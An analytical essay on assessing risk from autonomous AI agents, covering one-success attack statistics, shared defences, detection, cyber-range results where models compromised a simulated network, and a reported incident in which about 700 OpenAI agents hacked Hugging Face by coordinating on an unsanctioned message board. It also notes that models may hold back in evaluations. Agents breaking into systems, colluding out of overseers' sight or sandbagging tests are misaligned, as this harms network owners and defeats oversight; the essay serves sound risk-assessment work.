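A risk assessment has to consider first the narrow range of environments where the risk arises. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Poor performance at other companies would be little reason to doubt this, since the R&D in question takes place at Anthropic.

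### Harms that need only one success

A company that wants an agent to do its accounts needs the agent to succeed in that company's environment. An attacker willing to break into any computer network needs it to succeed in only one of many. A low average success rate therefore makes the agent useless for the accounts but may not prevent the break-in.

If an agent makes one attempt at each of *n* sites, and the attempts are independent with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one success is

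$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If an agent has an independent 5% chance of success at each of 100 sites, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a success rate of about 0.01% at each site. An evaluator would need around 30,000 attempts without a success to be reasonably confident of a rate that low.

Differences between sites make the problem worse. If the agent always succeeded at five of the 100 sites and never at the others, its average would still be 5%, but an attacker who tried every site would be certain to succeed at least once. An attacker who could recognise the five weak sites would need only one attempt. Uneven performance can therefore help someone who is free to choose a target, even though it makes the agent less valuable to an employer with offices in many places.

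Some serious harms require success at one particular site. Whether an agent could disrupt a given hospital, for example, depends more on that hospital's defences than on any average across sites. Other harms require success at many sites at once. Assessors should decide which kind of harm they are assessing before choosing a statistic.

Prepared environments can be more useful in a risk assessment than in a forecast of useful work. If an agent fails after testers have removed every obstacle unrelated to the dangerous skill, it will probably also fail where those obstacles remain. A test that overstates field performance then leaves a margin of safety. The inference breaks down if the scaffold is poor, some real targets are easier than the test, or the model holds back. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations.

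### A simulated network and a real break-in

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range. Both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had stronger security controls than the small, weakly defended range that a model first completed in April, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in.

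Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The article also lists reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

After twelve successes in twelve runs, the model's true success rate on the test network is probably at least 78%. The runs are weak evidence about the average real network, because they all took place in one environment. A company that wanted to use the model to test the security of 100 clients would still know little about how often it would succeed.

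A risk assessor can learn more from the result, because the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one break-in across many attempts, rather than the average success rate. Suppose only one real network in 100 is as easy for the model as the simulated one, and the model always fails at the rest. If it succeeds at 78% of the easy ones, it would still have about a 54% chance of getting into at least one of 100 randomly chosen networks, and a chance above 99.9% with 1,000. The test's lack of a security team is a more serious limitation than its small number of environments, because defenders can end a whole series of attempts. Because the safeguards were disabled, the result also shows only what the model can do, not what a user of the public version could get it to do.

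In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days in an environment that nobody had arranged for a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that together they pursued goals that none could have achieved alone.

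This incident shows that agents can succeed at such a task in at least one field environment. It does not provide a success rate, since people are more likely to hear about a break-in than about failed attempts elsewhere. The formula for independent attempts can also fail here. If no agent could have reached the goal alone, the formula gives a zero chance of success for any number of agents, but these 700 succeeded by sharing what they learned. An evaluator who tests agents one at a time can therefore underestimate what a group could do, even in the same environment.

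### Shared defences

Many real sites use the same software and security products, so an agent's results at different sites are not independent. If an agent fails against a product at one site, it will probably fail against the same product at another. The table shows how this changes the earlier example, assuming that the agent breaches either all the sites that share a defence or none of them.

| Defences at 100 sites, each with a 5% chance of failing | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
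|---|---|---|
| Independent at every site | 99.4% | 5 |
| Ten groups of ten sites, with one defence per group | 40% | 5 |
| One defence shared by all sites | 5% | 5 |

Shared defences make at least one success less likely, so the figure of 99.4% is too high for most real collections of sites, but they don't reduce the expected number of successes. In the last row, there is a 95% chance that no site is breached and a 5% chance that all 100 are. An assessor worried about any break-in at all would prefer shared defences, while one worried mainly about a disaster at many sites would prefer varied ones.

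Detection can matter more than either arrangement. If the sites are independent but one failed attempt in ten leads someone to stop the agent for good, its chance of ever succeeding falls from 99.4% to 34%. If half of all failures led to a permanent stop, the chance would be about 10%. These figures assume that stopping one agent ends the whole campaign, which would not be true if hundreds of copies were running separately or the attacker could start again with another account.

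Defenders can also share what they learn. If one site's owner finds a weakness in a common product, the maker can release a fix, which lowers the agent's chances at every site that installs it. Sites that are slow to install the fix remain vulnerable, and an agent that can choose its target needs only one of them.
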